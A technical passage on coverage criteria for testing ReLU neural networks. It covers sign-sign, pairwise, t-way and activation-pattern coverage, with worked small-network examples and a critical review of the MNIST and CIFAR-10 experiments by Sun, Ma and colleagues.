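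Unlike a Boolean condition, a ReLU also has no jump in its output where the sign changes. If the value of c₁ falls from 0.001 to −0.001, its output falls from 0.001 to 0, and d₁ receives 0.002 less than before. The sign change itself has almost no immediate effect on the next layer, though it does change whether the output follows further changes in the value. The size of the effect depends on how far above zero the neuron was.

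Some tests do show an independent effect. The first layer outputs 3.6, 0.8 and 0 on the input (1, −0.4), and 0, 0.8 and 0 on (0, −0.4). Of the first layer's outputs, only c₁'s changes, and d₁ falls from 1.6 to −5.6. These tests cover the same two neuron pairs as the original example, (c₁, d₁) and (c₁, d₃), and have the same score of 2/9, so SS coverage cannot distinguish the two cases.

A tester can check for independence directly by calculating the effect of switching off only the condition neuron. If that neuron is on with output v, and its weight to the decision neuron is w, switching it off changes the decision neuron's value from u to u − w · v. For the input (1, −0.4) the new value is 1.6 − 7.2 = −5.6, and for (0.1, 0) it is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The calculation needs only one test, but no real input may be able to produce the resulting combination of outputs.

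Another option is to add a fourth requirement, that the outputs of the other neurons stay nearly constant. This would bring SS coverage closer to MC/DC but make some pairs infeasible. One network in the experiments has a layer of 94 neurons that receives input from only 59, so the values in the larger layer can't all vary independently.

### Finding tests by linear programming

Existing images make poor test pairs for SS coverage, because two images usually differ in the signs of many neurons in a layer. Sun and colleagues therefore construct the second test from the first. Their main method is linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. It applies because a ReLU network is linear once the signs of its neurons are fixed.

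To cover a pair (c, d), the method

1. runs the network on a correctly labelled image x and records the activation signs,
2. reverses the signs of c and d, and keeps the signs of all other neurons in the layer of c and in every earlier hidden layer,
3. writes the new signs as constraints, so that a neuron with sign + must have a value u ≥ 0 and output u, and a neuron with sign − must have u < 0 and output 0, and
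4. asks a solver for the image y that satisfies these constraints with the smallest possible value of the largest change to any pixel.

In the small network, take (0.1, 0) as the starting input and (c₁, d₁) as the pair. The new first-layer pattern must be − + −, and under that pattern d₁ receives 14x₂. The constraints are

4x₁ + x₂ < 0, −2x₂ ≥ 0, −x₁ + x₂ < 0 and 14x₂ < 0,

and the solver minimises the larger of |x₁ − 0.1| and |x₂|. The best solution lies just beyond the point (0.02, −0.08), where the value of c₁ is exactly zero. The input (0.019, −0.081), for example, satisfies all the constraints. It differs from the starting input by 0.081 in each coordinate, whereas (0, −1) differs by up to 1. Sun and colleagues chose the numbers in their example for easy arithmetic and say that their algorithms find much better ones.

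Shortening the distance between the two tests does not make the effect independent. On (0.019, −0.081), c₂ outputs 0.162 and lowers d₁ by 1.134, which is more than the 0.8 that d₁ received from c₁ before, so c₂ alone would again have changed d₁'s sign. Keeping the tests close limits how far the other neurons can move, but the solver then stops as soon as both c and d have the required signs, which leaves at least one of them barely past zero.

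The definition of SS coverage allows neurons in earlier layers to change sign, but Sun and colleagues keep those signs fixed in their method because trying other combinations would take too long. The solver may therefore find no solution for one image although suitable tests exist elsewhere. Sun and colleagues try up to 40 randomly chosen images for each neuron pair before giving up, so a pair that remains uncovered may still be feasible. Their 2019 paper describes the method as guaranteed to return two tests if such tests exist, but the guarantee holds only for the pattern fixed in step 2.

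On three of Sun and colleagues' small networks, a single attempt took the solver between half a second and a second on a laptop, with problems of 862 to 1,164 variables. The time grew with the depth of the layer, because each earlier layer adds constraints. The method has to run for every neuron pair, so the team also tried versions that keep only the pairs with the largest weights or use groups of neurons in place of single ones.

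### Gradient search and concolic testing

Linear programming becomes too slow for networks with millions of neurons, and it does not work with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no linear pieces. For these cases, Sun and colleagues use a gradient-based search that starts from a known image x and a slightly altered copy y. If too many neurons other than c and d have changed sign, the search moves y back along the gradient of the network's output. Otherwise it moves y further out, adjusting the step size. The search ends when x and y cover the pair or it runs out of steps. It can easily miss suitable tests because it changes the image only along the gradient.

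Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") adds a way to choose where to search. In ordinary software, a concolic tool runs the program on an actual input, picks a path the run did not take, and solves constraints to find an input that takes it. Sun and colleagues apply the same cycle to networks with a tool that runs the network on existing tests and looks for the one that comes closest to covering some uncovered item. The tool then constructs a new input from that test by linear programming or another optimisation method. If the new input is close enough to a correctly labelled one, the tool adds it to the suite and repeats the cycle.

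For SS coverage, the tool picks the condition neuron whose value is closest to zero, since a small change to the input should reverse its sign. This speeds up the search but makes the independence problem worse. A neuron that is barely on has almost no output, so switching it off can hardly affect the decision neuron. Unless the decision neuron is also close to zero, most of the change in its value has to come from other neurons.

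### Results on ten MNIST networks

Sun and colleagues used linear programming to generate test suites for the ten MNIST networks on which neuron coverage had been so easy to achieve. Each network classified at least 97% of the validation images correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the ten networks for each criterion. The last column is the share of test pairs that were adversarial examples.

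| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

The coverage figures show that most neuron pairs in these networks are feasible and that the method can find tests for them. SS coverage was the hardest to achieve. It was below 90% on three networks, all with five hidden layers, and above 98% on the other seven. Sun and colleagues observed that pairs in deeper layers were harder to cover and suggested starting from more images. The method may be partly responsible, since it has to keep the signs of more neurons fixed when the pair is in a deeper layer.

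The number of adversarial examples found is weak evidence for the value of SS coverage as a criterion. The solver looks for the smallest change to a correctly labelled image that produces the required signs. An adversarial example needs a small change and a different label, and the solver is designed to keep the change small under any criterion. Testing whether the SS requirement helps to find adversarial examples would mean running the same solver with a different target, such as reversing the sign of one randomly chosen neuron, and comparing the results.

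Sun and colleagues compared their method with random testing. For each network, they took one image and tried 100,000 random inputs in which no pixel differed from the original by more than 0.1. They found adversarial examples for only one of the ten networks. This shows that random changes are an inefficient way to find such failures, but it does not separate the effect of the criterion from that of the solver, because the random tests used neither.

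The same difficulty affects a more striking result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Sun and colleagues used gradient search to reach over 90% SS coverage, and 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial examples. But the search creates its first altered image with the fast gradient sign method, a technique for producing adversarial examples, so this starting point may have caused many of the failures.

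The concolic experiments come closer to a fair comparison, because Sun and colleagues used one tool for several criteria. They counted a test as adversarial only if no pixel had changed by more than 0.3. The results favour neuron coverage:

| Criterion | Adversarial tests, MNIST | Adversarial tests, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The search for neuron coverage began with a single image, whereas the search for SS coverage began with 1,000 and targeted only some of the neurons, so the table doesn't prove that neuron coverage is better at finding failures. The share of adversarial examples depends heavily on the set-up. On MNIST, the same criterion produced at least 5.8% adversarial examples in one experiment and 0.02% in another.

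The experiment that began with only images of the digit 0 used no generated tests. Unlike neuron coverage, SS coverage started low and rose roughly in a straight line as Sun and colleagues added the other digits. Even with all 10,000 images, which form nearly 50 million pairs, it reached only about 30% or less. They conclude that SS coverage can measure how many tests differ in a meaningful way.

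SS coverage leaves more room to distinguish a narrow suite from a broad one. But each new digit also added about a thousand images, so the suite became larger as well as more varied. A larger suite has more pairs of tests that could differ in exactly one sign, so SS coverage might have risen even if all the new images had shown the digit 0. Comparing suites of equal size, some with one digit and some with all ten, would show how much of the increase was due to variety.

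## Pairwise and t-way coverage within a layer

Pairwise coverage requires that, for every pair of neurons in a layer, the suite contain a test with both on, a test with both off, and a test for each case where only one is on. Sign-sign coverage does not by itself require two neurons of the same layer to be on together. T-way coverage extends the pairwise requirement to every on-off combination of every group of t neurons in the layer. There are 2^t combinations per group, so a pair has four and a group of three has eight. *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019) takes the idea from combinatorial testing, which software engineers use for programs with many inputs or configuration options.

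### Most software failures involve few factors

A program might fail whenever the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, whatever its other inputs are. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker) calls this a two-way interaction, because the failure depends on two inputs together. A suite that tries every pair of values for every two inputs will trigger the failure, even if the tester doesn't know which two inputs matter.

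Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many factors it takes to cause real software failures. Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, analysed 15 years of software failures that led to recalls of medical devices but caused no death or injury. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a single factor caused 65% of the faults in the medical data, and one or two factors caused 96%. Faults in a browser and a server tended to involve more factors, but no failure in their data involved more than six. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* puts the share of failures triggered by two interacting variables at 70% to 95%. This presumably includes single-factor failures, since those alone made up 65% in medical devices.

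If every failure can be triggered by a combination of t or fewer factors, a test suite that covers every t-way combination is almost as good as an exhaustive one. Kuhn and colleagues call this the interaction rule. The tester still has to pick a few representative values for an input with a wide range, such as pressure, and the rule does not address timing problems.

This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, because each test sets every factor and so covers one combination from every group of factors. A system with 34 on-off switches has 17 billion possible settings, but 33 tests are enough to cover all combinations of any three switches, and 85 tests cover all combinations of any four.

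Ten tests can cover all four on/off combinations for every pair among as many as 126 switches. In the first test, every switch is off. Each switch is on in exactly five of the other nine tests, with a different set of five for each switch. Any two sets of five out of nine overlap, so some test has both switches on. The two sets are different but the same size, so each switch is also on in some test where the other is off. There are 126 ways to choose five tests out of nine, so there are enough sets for 126 switches.

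Covering all pairs of values is sometimes not enough, though. NIST had 36,626 tests for a standard that governs how programs interact with web pages. Kuhn and colleagues replaced them with 702 tests that covered all pairs, and found 27 of the 72 failures. Covering all combinations of three values took 1,342 tests and found no more failures. Covering all combinations of four took 1,818 tests and found all 72.

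A network simulator gave a similar result. A pairwise suite of 28 tests found no configurations that made the simulated network lock up, while random suites of the same size found between 0.25 and 0.75 on average. The combinatorial suite clearly did better only at four-way coverage, where its 752 tests found 14 such configurations and random suites found 10 to 13.

### Neurons are not switches

Ma and colleagues treat the neurons in a layer as two-valued factors, like the inputs and settings in the NIST data. But a tester can choose those inputs and settings, and can't directly choose the sign of a neuron. Each test is an image, which determines the signs of all the neurons at once. The ten-test scheme would require ten images that produce ten prescribed patterns, and such images may not exist.

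A deeper doubt concerns why software failures involve so few factors. Kuhn and colleagues report that the number of conditions in 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions from avionics software followed roughly the same distribution as the number of factors in the faults of untested software. This suggests that most failures depend on only one or two factors because programmers mostly write branches with one or two conditions.

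A neuron has no such limit, because it adds up contributions from the whole previous layer. Suppose a neuron receives 64 inputs, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off, with weights of 1 and a bias of −39.5. It switches on when at least 40 inputs are on. If training had set the bias to −38.5 instead, the neuron would give the wrong result only when exactly 39 inputs are on. A test suite could cover every on/off combination of every six inputs, six being the largest number of factors in the NIST data, and still never have exactly 39 on.

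Kuhn and colleagues also contrast software with the physical experiments for which statisticians first designed such test plans. An interaction in those experiments raises or lowers a measured quantity, whereas in software it usually sends the program down a different path. Neurons resemble the physical experiments, since a combination of neurons shifts a sum and the program runs the same code either way.

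Trained networks may be easier to test than the example with 64 equal weights suggests. If a few large weights dominate a neuron's sum, a small group of inputs will usually decide its sign. Checking this would require counting how many neurons a failure needs, as NIST did for factors. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the DeepCT paper, suggests that its results point to a similar conclusion for networks. However, it tests only pairs and leaves the effect of t to future work. Without a comparison with single neurons and groups of three, its results can't show how many neurons a failure needs.

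### Three ways to score the same tests

Ma and colleagues count a neuron as on if its output is greater than zero and as off otherwise, so the only difference from the activation sign is that a value of exactly zero counts as off. Let G be the set of all groups of t neurons in a layer, and let s(g) be the number of sign settings that the suite produces for group g. They define three scores:

- **Dense coverage** is the share of all settings that the suite produces, or the sum of s(g) over all groups divided by 2^t · |G|. This is what t-way coverage means when the name stands alone.
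- **Sparse coverage** is the share of groups for which the suite produces every setting, so that s(g) = 2^t.
- **(p, t)-completeness** is the share of groups for which the suite produces at least a fraction p of the settings, so that s(g)/2^t ≥ p.

Their example is a layer of four neurons and a suite of four tests with the patterns − − − −, − + − +, + − + − and + + + +. The layer has six pairs with four settings each, or 24 settings in total. The first and third neurons always have the same sign, and so do the second and fourth, so the tests cover only two settings for each of these pairs. They cover all four settings for each of the other four pairs. Dense coverage is 20/24, or 83%, and sparse coverage is 4/6, or 67%. The (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100% because the tests cover at least half of the settings for every pair.

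Dense coverage looks high for very small test sets. Any single test produces one of the four settings for every pair, so the pairwise score is 25% after one test. Sparse coverage stays at zero until at least the fourth test.

Full pairwise coverage implies that every neuron has been both on and off, as long as its layer has at least two neurons, so it is stronger than neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. Similarly, full three-way coverage implies full pairwise coverage in any layer with at least three neurons.

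Adding tests never lowers any of the three scores, and the order of the tests doesn't affect them. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) count both properties among the core principles of coverage criteria and point out that NLC, a more recent layer-wise measure that uses the covariances between neurons, has neither.

### Six tests for three neurons

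The first layer of the small network has three neurons, which form three pairs with 12 settings in all. The table adds one test at a time, first the two from suite A and then the two from suite B.

| Input | First-layer pattern | Pair settings covered so far | Second-layer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | + − + | 3 | + − + |
| (0, −1) | − + − | 6 | − + + |
| (−1, 1) | − − + | 8 | + − + |
| (0.1, −0.1) | + + − | 10 | − + + |
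| (1, 0.5) | + − − | 11 | + + − |
| (−1, −0.5) | − + + | 12 | − + + |

Suite A has full neuron coverage but covers only half of the pair settings. Suite B alone also covers 6 of the 12, so pairwise coverage does not rank one suite above the other. But it does give a tester with suite A a reason to add suite B, because the settings suite A misses include the one where c₁ and c₂ are both on.

Three switches would need only four tests, for instance − − −, − + +, + − + and + + −. The three neurons need six because their values before the ReLU are tied together. Since u₁ = 4x₁ + x₂, u₂ = −2x₂ and u₃ = −x₁ + x₂, every input satisfies

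u₁ + 2.5 · u₂ + 4 · u₃ = 0.

Three negative values can't add up to zero, so no input switches off all three neurons. Three values of zero or more add up to zero only if each is zero, which happens only at the origin, the input (0, 0). Away from the origin, six of the eight patterns are left, and the suite must cover all six. For example, c₁ and c₂ are both on only in + + −, because + + + is unavailable, and both off only in − − +. The other two pairs require the remaining four patterns in the same way.

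If the tester allows the origin, four tests are again enough: the origin, + − −, − + − and − − +. But the origin covers the both-on setting for each pair only because zero counts as +. All three neurons output zero there, so the next layer receives only zeros from them.

As with SS coverage, the signs do not show how strongly the neurons respond. The input (0.1, −0.0001) also counts as turning on both c₁ and c₂, although c₂ outputs only 0.0002.

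### Settings that no input can produce

All 12 pair settings in the first layer are feasible, even though one of its eight three-way settings, − − −, is not. The second layer already has infeasible pairs. Write v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the outputs of the first layer after the ReLU, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the values of the second-layer neurons before it. The weights give

d₁ + 2 · d₃ = v₂ + 19 · v₃ and d₂ + 3 · d₃ = 18 · v₂ + 22 · v₃.

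ReLU outputs are never negative, so neither sum can be negative. Therefore d₁ and d₃ are never both off, and d₂ and d₃ are never both off. The other ten settings are all feasible, because the inputs (0, 1), (0, −1), (0.1, 0) and (−6, −1) together produce them.

The highest possible pairwise coverage of this layer is therefore 10/12, or 83%. Sparse coverage can't exceed 1/3, because a pair with even one infeasible setting never counts, and only the pair d₁ and d₂ has none. The (0.75, 2)-completeness can still reach 100%, since every pair can show at least three of its four settings. A completeness score with p below 1 can reach 100% despite some infeasible settings, but it can also do so when the tester has missed feasible ones.

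In a larger network, the tester usually doesn't know the highest coverage a suite can reach. For the first hidden layer, one linear program can determine whether any image produces a given setting, because the layer's values depend directly on the pixels. For a deeper layer, the solver would need a separate attempt for every pattern of the earlier neurons, and there are often too many patterns to try. When a suite stalls at 83%, the tester therefore often can't tell whether it covers every achievable setting or misses about a sixth of them.

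This makes pairwise coverage awkward as a stopping rule, because the tester must identify infeasible settings before excluding them from the count. Some settings may also be feasible only for images that don't look like any digit, and the tester then has to decide whether to test those settings.

### What DeepCT found

Ma and colleagues tested two fully connected networks for the MNIST digits, both with a test accuracy of about 97.5%. The first had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, and the second had 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84. Counting only pairs of neurons within the same layer, the first network has 18,112 pair settings and the second has 42,840.

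Their tool starts from a correctly labelled image and works through the layers in order. In each layer, it

1. lists the pair settings that the tests so far have not produced,
2. picks one of them at random and looks for the closest image that produces it, using the linear programming method of Sun and colleagues, and
3. crosses off every setting that the new image produces and checks whether the image is an adversarial example.

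It repeats these steps until it has covered the layer or run out of time.

Before using the tool, Ma and colleagues tried random testing on 1,000 images. They made 10,000 copies of each, changing every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.15. This found adversarial examples for 194 images on the first network and 178 on the second. They then excluded the 266 images for which random testing had succeeded on at least one network and drew 50 from the remaining 734.

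The table shows averages over these 50 images. The rows for DeepCT are cumulative, so "layers 1–3" includes all the tests for the first two layers.

| Network | Tests aimed at | Number of tests | Sparse | Dense | (0.75, 2)-completeness | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | random | 10,000 | 2.28% | 34.95% | 3.75% | 0% |
| First | layer 1 | 4,073 | 60.27% | 81.56% | 70.98% | 0.29% |
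| First | layers 1–2 | 6,768 | 76.94% | 91.98% | 91.30% | 2.17% |
| First | layers 1–3 | 8,032 | 93.62% | 98.23% | 99.32% | 9.91% |
| Second | random | 10,000 | 1.18% | 32.56% | 2.10% | 0% |
| Second | layer 1 | 8,547 | 46.96% | 75.10% | 61.50% | 1.87% |
| Second | layers 1–3 | 13,129 | 97.15% | 99.05% | 99.03% | 8.84% |
| Second | layers 1–5 | 13,351 | 97.81% | 99.21% | 99.03% | 9.98% |

Random testing scored 0% because Ma and colleagues had removed every image on which it worked. They reasoned that such images are fragile and would have inflated the share of adversarial examples for DeepCT too. That is sensible, but it means the figures can't measure how much better DeepCT is than random testing. The more informative result is that DeepCT found adversarial examples within the 0.15 limit for all 50 images on both networks, after 10,000 random attempts per image had found none.

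On the first network, the random tests reached a (0.5, 2)-completeness of only 33.75%, so about two thirds of all pairs showed the same single setting in all 10,000 tests. Dense coverage was barely above the 25% that one test achieves. But all 10,000 tests were slightly noisy copies of the same picture, and small random changes to many pixels largely cancel out in a neuron's sum. Ten thousand different digits would probably cover far more, so these results are weak evidence of how hard pairwise coverage is to reach with ordinary images.

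DeepCT's coverage shows that most pair settings in these networks are feasible for some input. On the second network, about 2% of pairs were still incomplete at the end, either because a setting was infeasible or because the search had failed. If neurons could be set independently, ten tests would have covered all pairs in every layer of either network, but DeepCT generated 8,032 and 13,351 on average. The excess is partly due to dependencies between neurons. It may also be partly due to the search, which targets one randomly chosen setting at a time, and Ma and colleagues expected better strategies to need fewer tests.

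The adversarial examples were spread unevenly over the layers. Multiplying the averages for the first network gives a rough count of 12 adversarial examples among the 4,073 tests for the first layer, 135 among the 2,695 for the second and 650 among the 1,264 for the third. About half of the tests for the third layer were adversarial, although pairwise coverage was already at 92% when the tool reached that layer. Ma and colleagues conclude that some layers may deserve more intensive testing than others.

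The depth of the target layer may explain this better than the pairing of neurons does. The third layer is the last one before the output, so changing the signs of its neurons affects the label most directly. Like the experiments on SS coverage, these experiments lack a comparison run of the same solver with single neurons as targets.

### Triplets across two layers

Sekhon and Fleming objected that DeepCT leaves out the relationship between layers and that sign-sign coverage leaves out combinations within a layer. They tried to include both in their own criterion. Each coverage item is a triplet of two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and the suite must produce all four settings of each of the three pairs. One pair lies within the earlier layer, and the other two each link a neuron in that layer to the neuron in the next.

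A triplet therefore requires 12 settings, but not all eight combinations of its three neurons. The patterns − − −, − + +, + − + and + + − cover all 12, although the neuron in the later layer is never on while both of the others are. A suite with full triplet coverage could thus miss a fault that occurs only when two neurons together switch on a third.

Sekhon and Fleming also say that the criterion captures the independent effect of a neuron on the next layer, as MC/DC does for conditions. It does so only weakly, because the suite must show the later neuron both on and off for each sign of the earlier one, but all the other neurons may change between these tests. The suite could therefore produce all four settings even if the weight between the two neurons were zero.

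Sekhon and Fleming tested the criterion on the three LeNet networks for MNIST. Ten random images covered 8.9% on average, and 550 images from a guided search covered 31%. They consider the low figure for random images a good sign because a useful criterion should be hard to satisfy by chance. On LeNet-1, the 550 guided images covered only about 11.6%. They say this is because most images switch on all of its neurons, so settings with a neuron off seldom occur. Their search changed only the brightness of an image, which may be a poor way to switch neurons off. Other settings may be impossible for any image to produce, and the score does not distinguish these from settings that the search failed to reach.

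LeNet-5 has 651,720 triplets, and updating their coverage took 2.08 seconds on average. The criterion is less demanding than it looks from this count, because many triplets share the same pair of neurons. With layers of 6, 6, 16, 16, 120, 84, 10 and 10 neurons, which give exactly this number of triplets, the requirements reduce to 24,269 different pairs.

Of the 550 guided images, 483 (87.8%) were failures. Sekhon and Fleming compare this with at most 11% for the criteria of Sun and colleagues and less than 10% for DeepCT, but the figures measure different things. The other two experiments counted adversarial examples, whereas Sekhon and Fleming used the oracle of Pei and colleagues, which counts any disagreement between the networks as a failure. They admit that this oracle flags some images that the tested network labels correctly.

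Their generator also differed from the solver used in the other two experiments. It searched for disagreement as well as coverage, and it started from all images, including any on which the networks already disagreed. The high share of failures may therefore be due to the oracle, the search or the starting images, so it does not show that triplets find more faults than pairs.

### Pairwise coverage and SS coverage cannot be ranked

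Pairwise coverage and sign-sign coverage both involve more than one neuron, but full coverage on one does not guarantee full coverage on the other.

A suite with the patterns − − −, − + +, + − + and + + − has full pairwise coverage of a layer of three neurons that can produce every sign pattern. But any two of these patterns differ in exactly two signs, so no two tests differ in the sign of just one neuron. SS coverage of the pairs between this layer and the next is therefore zero, whatever the neurons in the next layer do.

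The opposite case occurs in a layer of two neurons tested with the patterns − −, + − and − +. The first and second tests differ only in the sign of the first neuron, and the first and third differ only in the sign of the second. Suppose the next layer has one neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5, and each neuron in the earlier layer outputs 1 when it is on. The later neuron receives −0.5 in the first test and 0.5 in the other two, so its sign changes in both pairs of tests and SS coverage is full. The two earlier neurons are never on together, so pairwise coverage is 3/4.

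This second suite has the same form as an MC/DC suite for the decision (A or B), where three tests are also enough: both conditions false, only A true, and only B true. Neither suite would reveal a fault that appears only when both are on, such as the clown with the red nose that Pei and colleagues imagined.

Dependencies between neurons can narrow the gap. In the small network, full pairwise coverage of the first layer away from the origin requires all six patterns, which include some that differ in only one sign. With the six inputs in the earlier table, SS coverage is 5/9. The suite covers all three neuron pairs with c₂ as the condition neuron, two of the three with c₃, and none with c₁. Two pairs of tests change only the sign of c₁ in the first layer, but no second-layer neuron changes sign in either pair.

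## Whole activation patterns and how the number of items grows

A suite with full pairwise or SS coverage can still miss combinations of three or more neurons. The most demanding criterion based on activation signs includes these combinations, because it requires every activation pattern that the whole network can produce. Even a suite that meets this criterion does not prove the network correct, and there are usually far too many patterns to cover.

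### One formula for each pattern

When all the signs are fixed, the network computes one affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In the small network the constant is zero because all biases are zero. For example, for every input with the pattern + − + in both layers, the second layer outputs 7x₁ + 3x₂, 0 and −13x₁ + 8x₂.

The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, since each sign adds one linear inequality. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that each such region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A pattern therefore never belongs to two separate regions.

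The small network has six hidden neurons and so 2^6 = 64 conceivable patterns. Away from the origin, only 12 of them occur:

| First-layer pattern | Second-layer patterns that occur with it |
|---|---|
| + − − | + + − |
| + − + | + + −, + + +, + − + |
| − − + | + − + |
| − + + | + − +, − − +, − + + |
| − + − | − + + |
| + + − | − + +, + + +, + + − |

Each region is a wedge with its tip at the origin. The narrowest has the first-layer pattern + + − and the second-layer pattern + + +. It is 2.6 degrees wide and contains the input (1, −0.47). A test in a random direction lands there about once in 138 tries, so a set of 100 such tests would miss it almost half the time.

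### Safety coverage

Sun and colleagues call the criterion "safety coverage" and define its score as the share of regions that contain at least one test. They compare it to path coverage in ordinary software, which requires a test for every route through the program.

Sign-sign coverage and t-way coverage depend only on signs. If two inputs cover an SS pair, any two tests with the same two patterns cover it too. Full safety coverage therefore implies full coverage on both criteria, provided the tester does not count infeasible items. In the small network, 12 tests, one in each region, cover all nine SS pairs and all 22 feasible pair settings.

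Full safety coverage does not guarantee coverage under criteria that depend on the size of a neuron's output. A neuron may output 0.1 for one input in a region and 100 for another, and either input covers the region. A suite can therefore have full safety coverage but low k-multisection coverage.

### Why a full score is not a proof

Safety coverage can miss a fault even in a network with one input x and one hidden neuron. Suppose the network computes ReLU(x) − 1 and labels the input "high" if the result is zero or more and "low" otherwise, but the correct boundary between the labels is x = 1.5. The hidden neuron has two patterns, − for x < 0 and + for x ≥ 0.

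| Input | Pattern | Network's output | Network's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | − | −1 | low | low |
| 2 | + | 1 | high | high |
| 1.2 | + | 0.2 | high | low |

The tests −1 and 2 cover both patterns, and both pass. But the network gives the wrong label for every input from 1 up to 1.5.

Counting the sign of the output as part of the pattern would not help, because it would split the + region at x = 1 and require a third test, such as 0.5, which the network also labels correctly. The regions depend on the network's own weights, so they do not show where the boundary between the labels should be.

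One test per region would reveal more if the tester knew the correct numerical output. If the intended function is ReLU(x) − 1.5, the output for x = 2 should be 0.5, not 1, so a single test exposes the fault. An affine function of d inputs has d + 1 coefficients, so d + 1 well-chosen tests in a region determine it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each region would need 785 tests. However, the oracle for a classifier usually supplies only a label.

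Sun's co-author Xiaowei Huang writes in the slides for a talk, also titled *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, that traversing all activation patterns amounts to formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated requirement. This is correct only if a tool examines every input in each region, which a linear program can do. In the example, it would search for an x with x ≥ 0, x − 1 ≥ 0 and x < 1.5, and find 1.2 or another wrongly labelled input. But this requires a rule that gives the correct label throughout the region. Nobody has such a rule for images, so the usual requirement is that the label must not change within some distance of a known image.

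Sun and colleagues credit safety coverage to *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), but that paper instead covers a grid of altered images around one original, in which every pixel value differs from the original by a multiple of a step τ. Unlike pattern coverage, it also requires that the network's confidence not change too quickly between neighbouring grid images. If this condition holds and no grid image within a distance D of the original gets a different label, Wicker and colleagues conclude that no other image within that distance does either.

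Their condition is τ ≤ 2ℓ/h, where h limits how much the confidence can change per unit of total pixel change, and ℓ is the smallest change in confidence that accompanies a change of label. The proof assumes that every image lies within a total distance of τ/2 from some grid image. This holds for a single pixel, but an image halfway between grid values on all 784 pixels is 392τ from the nearest grid image, so the step would have to be 784 times smaller. Even a coarse grid with three possible values per pixel contains 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits. Wicker and colleagues search the grid selectively and get the guarantee only if the search is complete.

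### How many patterns occur

For the first layer, geometry gives an exact upper limit on the number of patterns. Each neuron changes sign where its value is zero. With two inputs this is a line, with three a plane, and with d inputs a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, called a hyperplane. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can create. The first n − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So

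R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

and with R(0, d) = R(n, 0) = 1 this gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.

Three neurons and two inputs allow 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The first layer of the small network has only six, because all three lines pass through the origin.

The limit is useful only if the layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. A layer of 78 neurons has at most 3,082 patterns when the network has two inputs. With 78 or more inputs, the limit is 2^78, or about 3 × 10^23, which is the total number of conceivable patterns. A network for MNIST has 784 inputs, so the limit excludes no patterns for a first layer of this size.

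In deeper layers, the surface on which a neuron changes sign bends wherever an earlier neuron changes sign. It can therefore cross the other surfaces more often, and the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions typical networks have. For random weights and biases, under certain conditions, they prove that the average number per unit volume of input space is at most

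(T · N)^d / d!

for N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d and T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons' values change and how concentrated their biases are. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. If a network has fewer neurons than inputs, however, the theorem gives only 2^N.

They also counted regions in trained networks, but only along lines and planes through the input space. In planes through the origin and two MNIST training images, the number of regions started at about N²/2 and changed little over 20 rounds of training. Along lines through the origin and one image, a network with 96 neurons had about 96 regions. On a line, a new region begins only where some neuron's value passes through zero, so each neuron changed sign about once on average.

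More regions would have helped some networks trained to memorise random labels, because the correct label then changes irregularly from one input to the next. On random points in a plane, a network with 96 neurons started with about 4,600 regions, and training increased that number by at most a small factor.

These counts are small compared with the theoretical maximum but still large compared with a test suite. For a network with 260 neurons, N²/2 is 33,800, so a single plane would contain over three times as many regions as the MNIST test set has images. The general form of the rule, N^d/d!, gives about 4 × 10^17 regions for a ten-dimensional slice. A suite of 10,000 tests exercises at most 10,000 patterns. The tester also usually doesn't know how many patterns are feasible, so they can't calculate the suite's safety coverage.

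### Counting the items

One of the ten MNIST networks that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons, or 260 in total. The table gives the number of coverage items for this network and for one with every hidden layer twice as wide.

| Criterion | Items, 260 neurons | Items, 520 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 260 | 520 |
| SS coverage | 12,793 | 51,172 |
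| Pairwise coverage | 34,412 | 138,688 |
| Three-way coverage | 1,538,456 | 12,582,944 |
| Four-way coverage | 52,017,040 | 869,333,232 |
| Patterns of the whole network | 2^260 | 2^520 |

The SS figure is the number of hidden neuron pairs in adjacent layers, 78·62 + 62·73 + 73·47. For t-way coverage, a layer of n neurons has C(n, t) groups of t neurons, each with 2^t settings. The last row counts all 2^260 patterns, a 79-digit number, whether or not any input can produce them.

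Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the number of SS pairs. It multiplies the number of t-way settings by slightly more than 2^t, since

2^t · C(n, t) = 2^t · n(n − 1)…(n − t + 1) / t!

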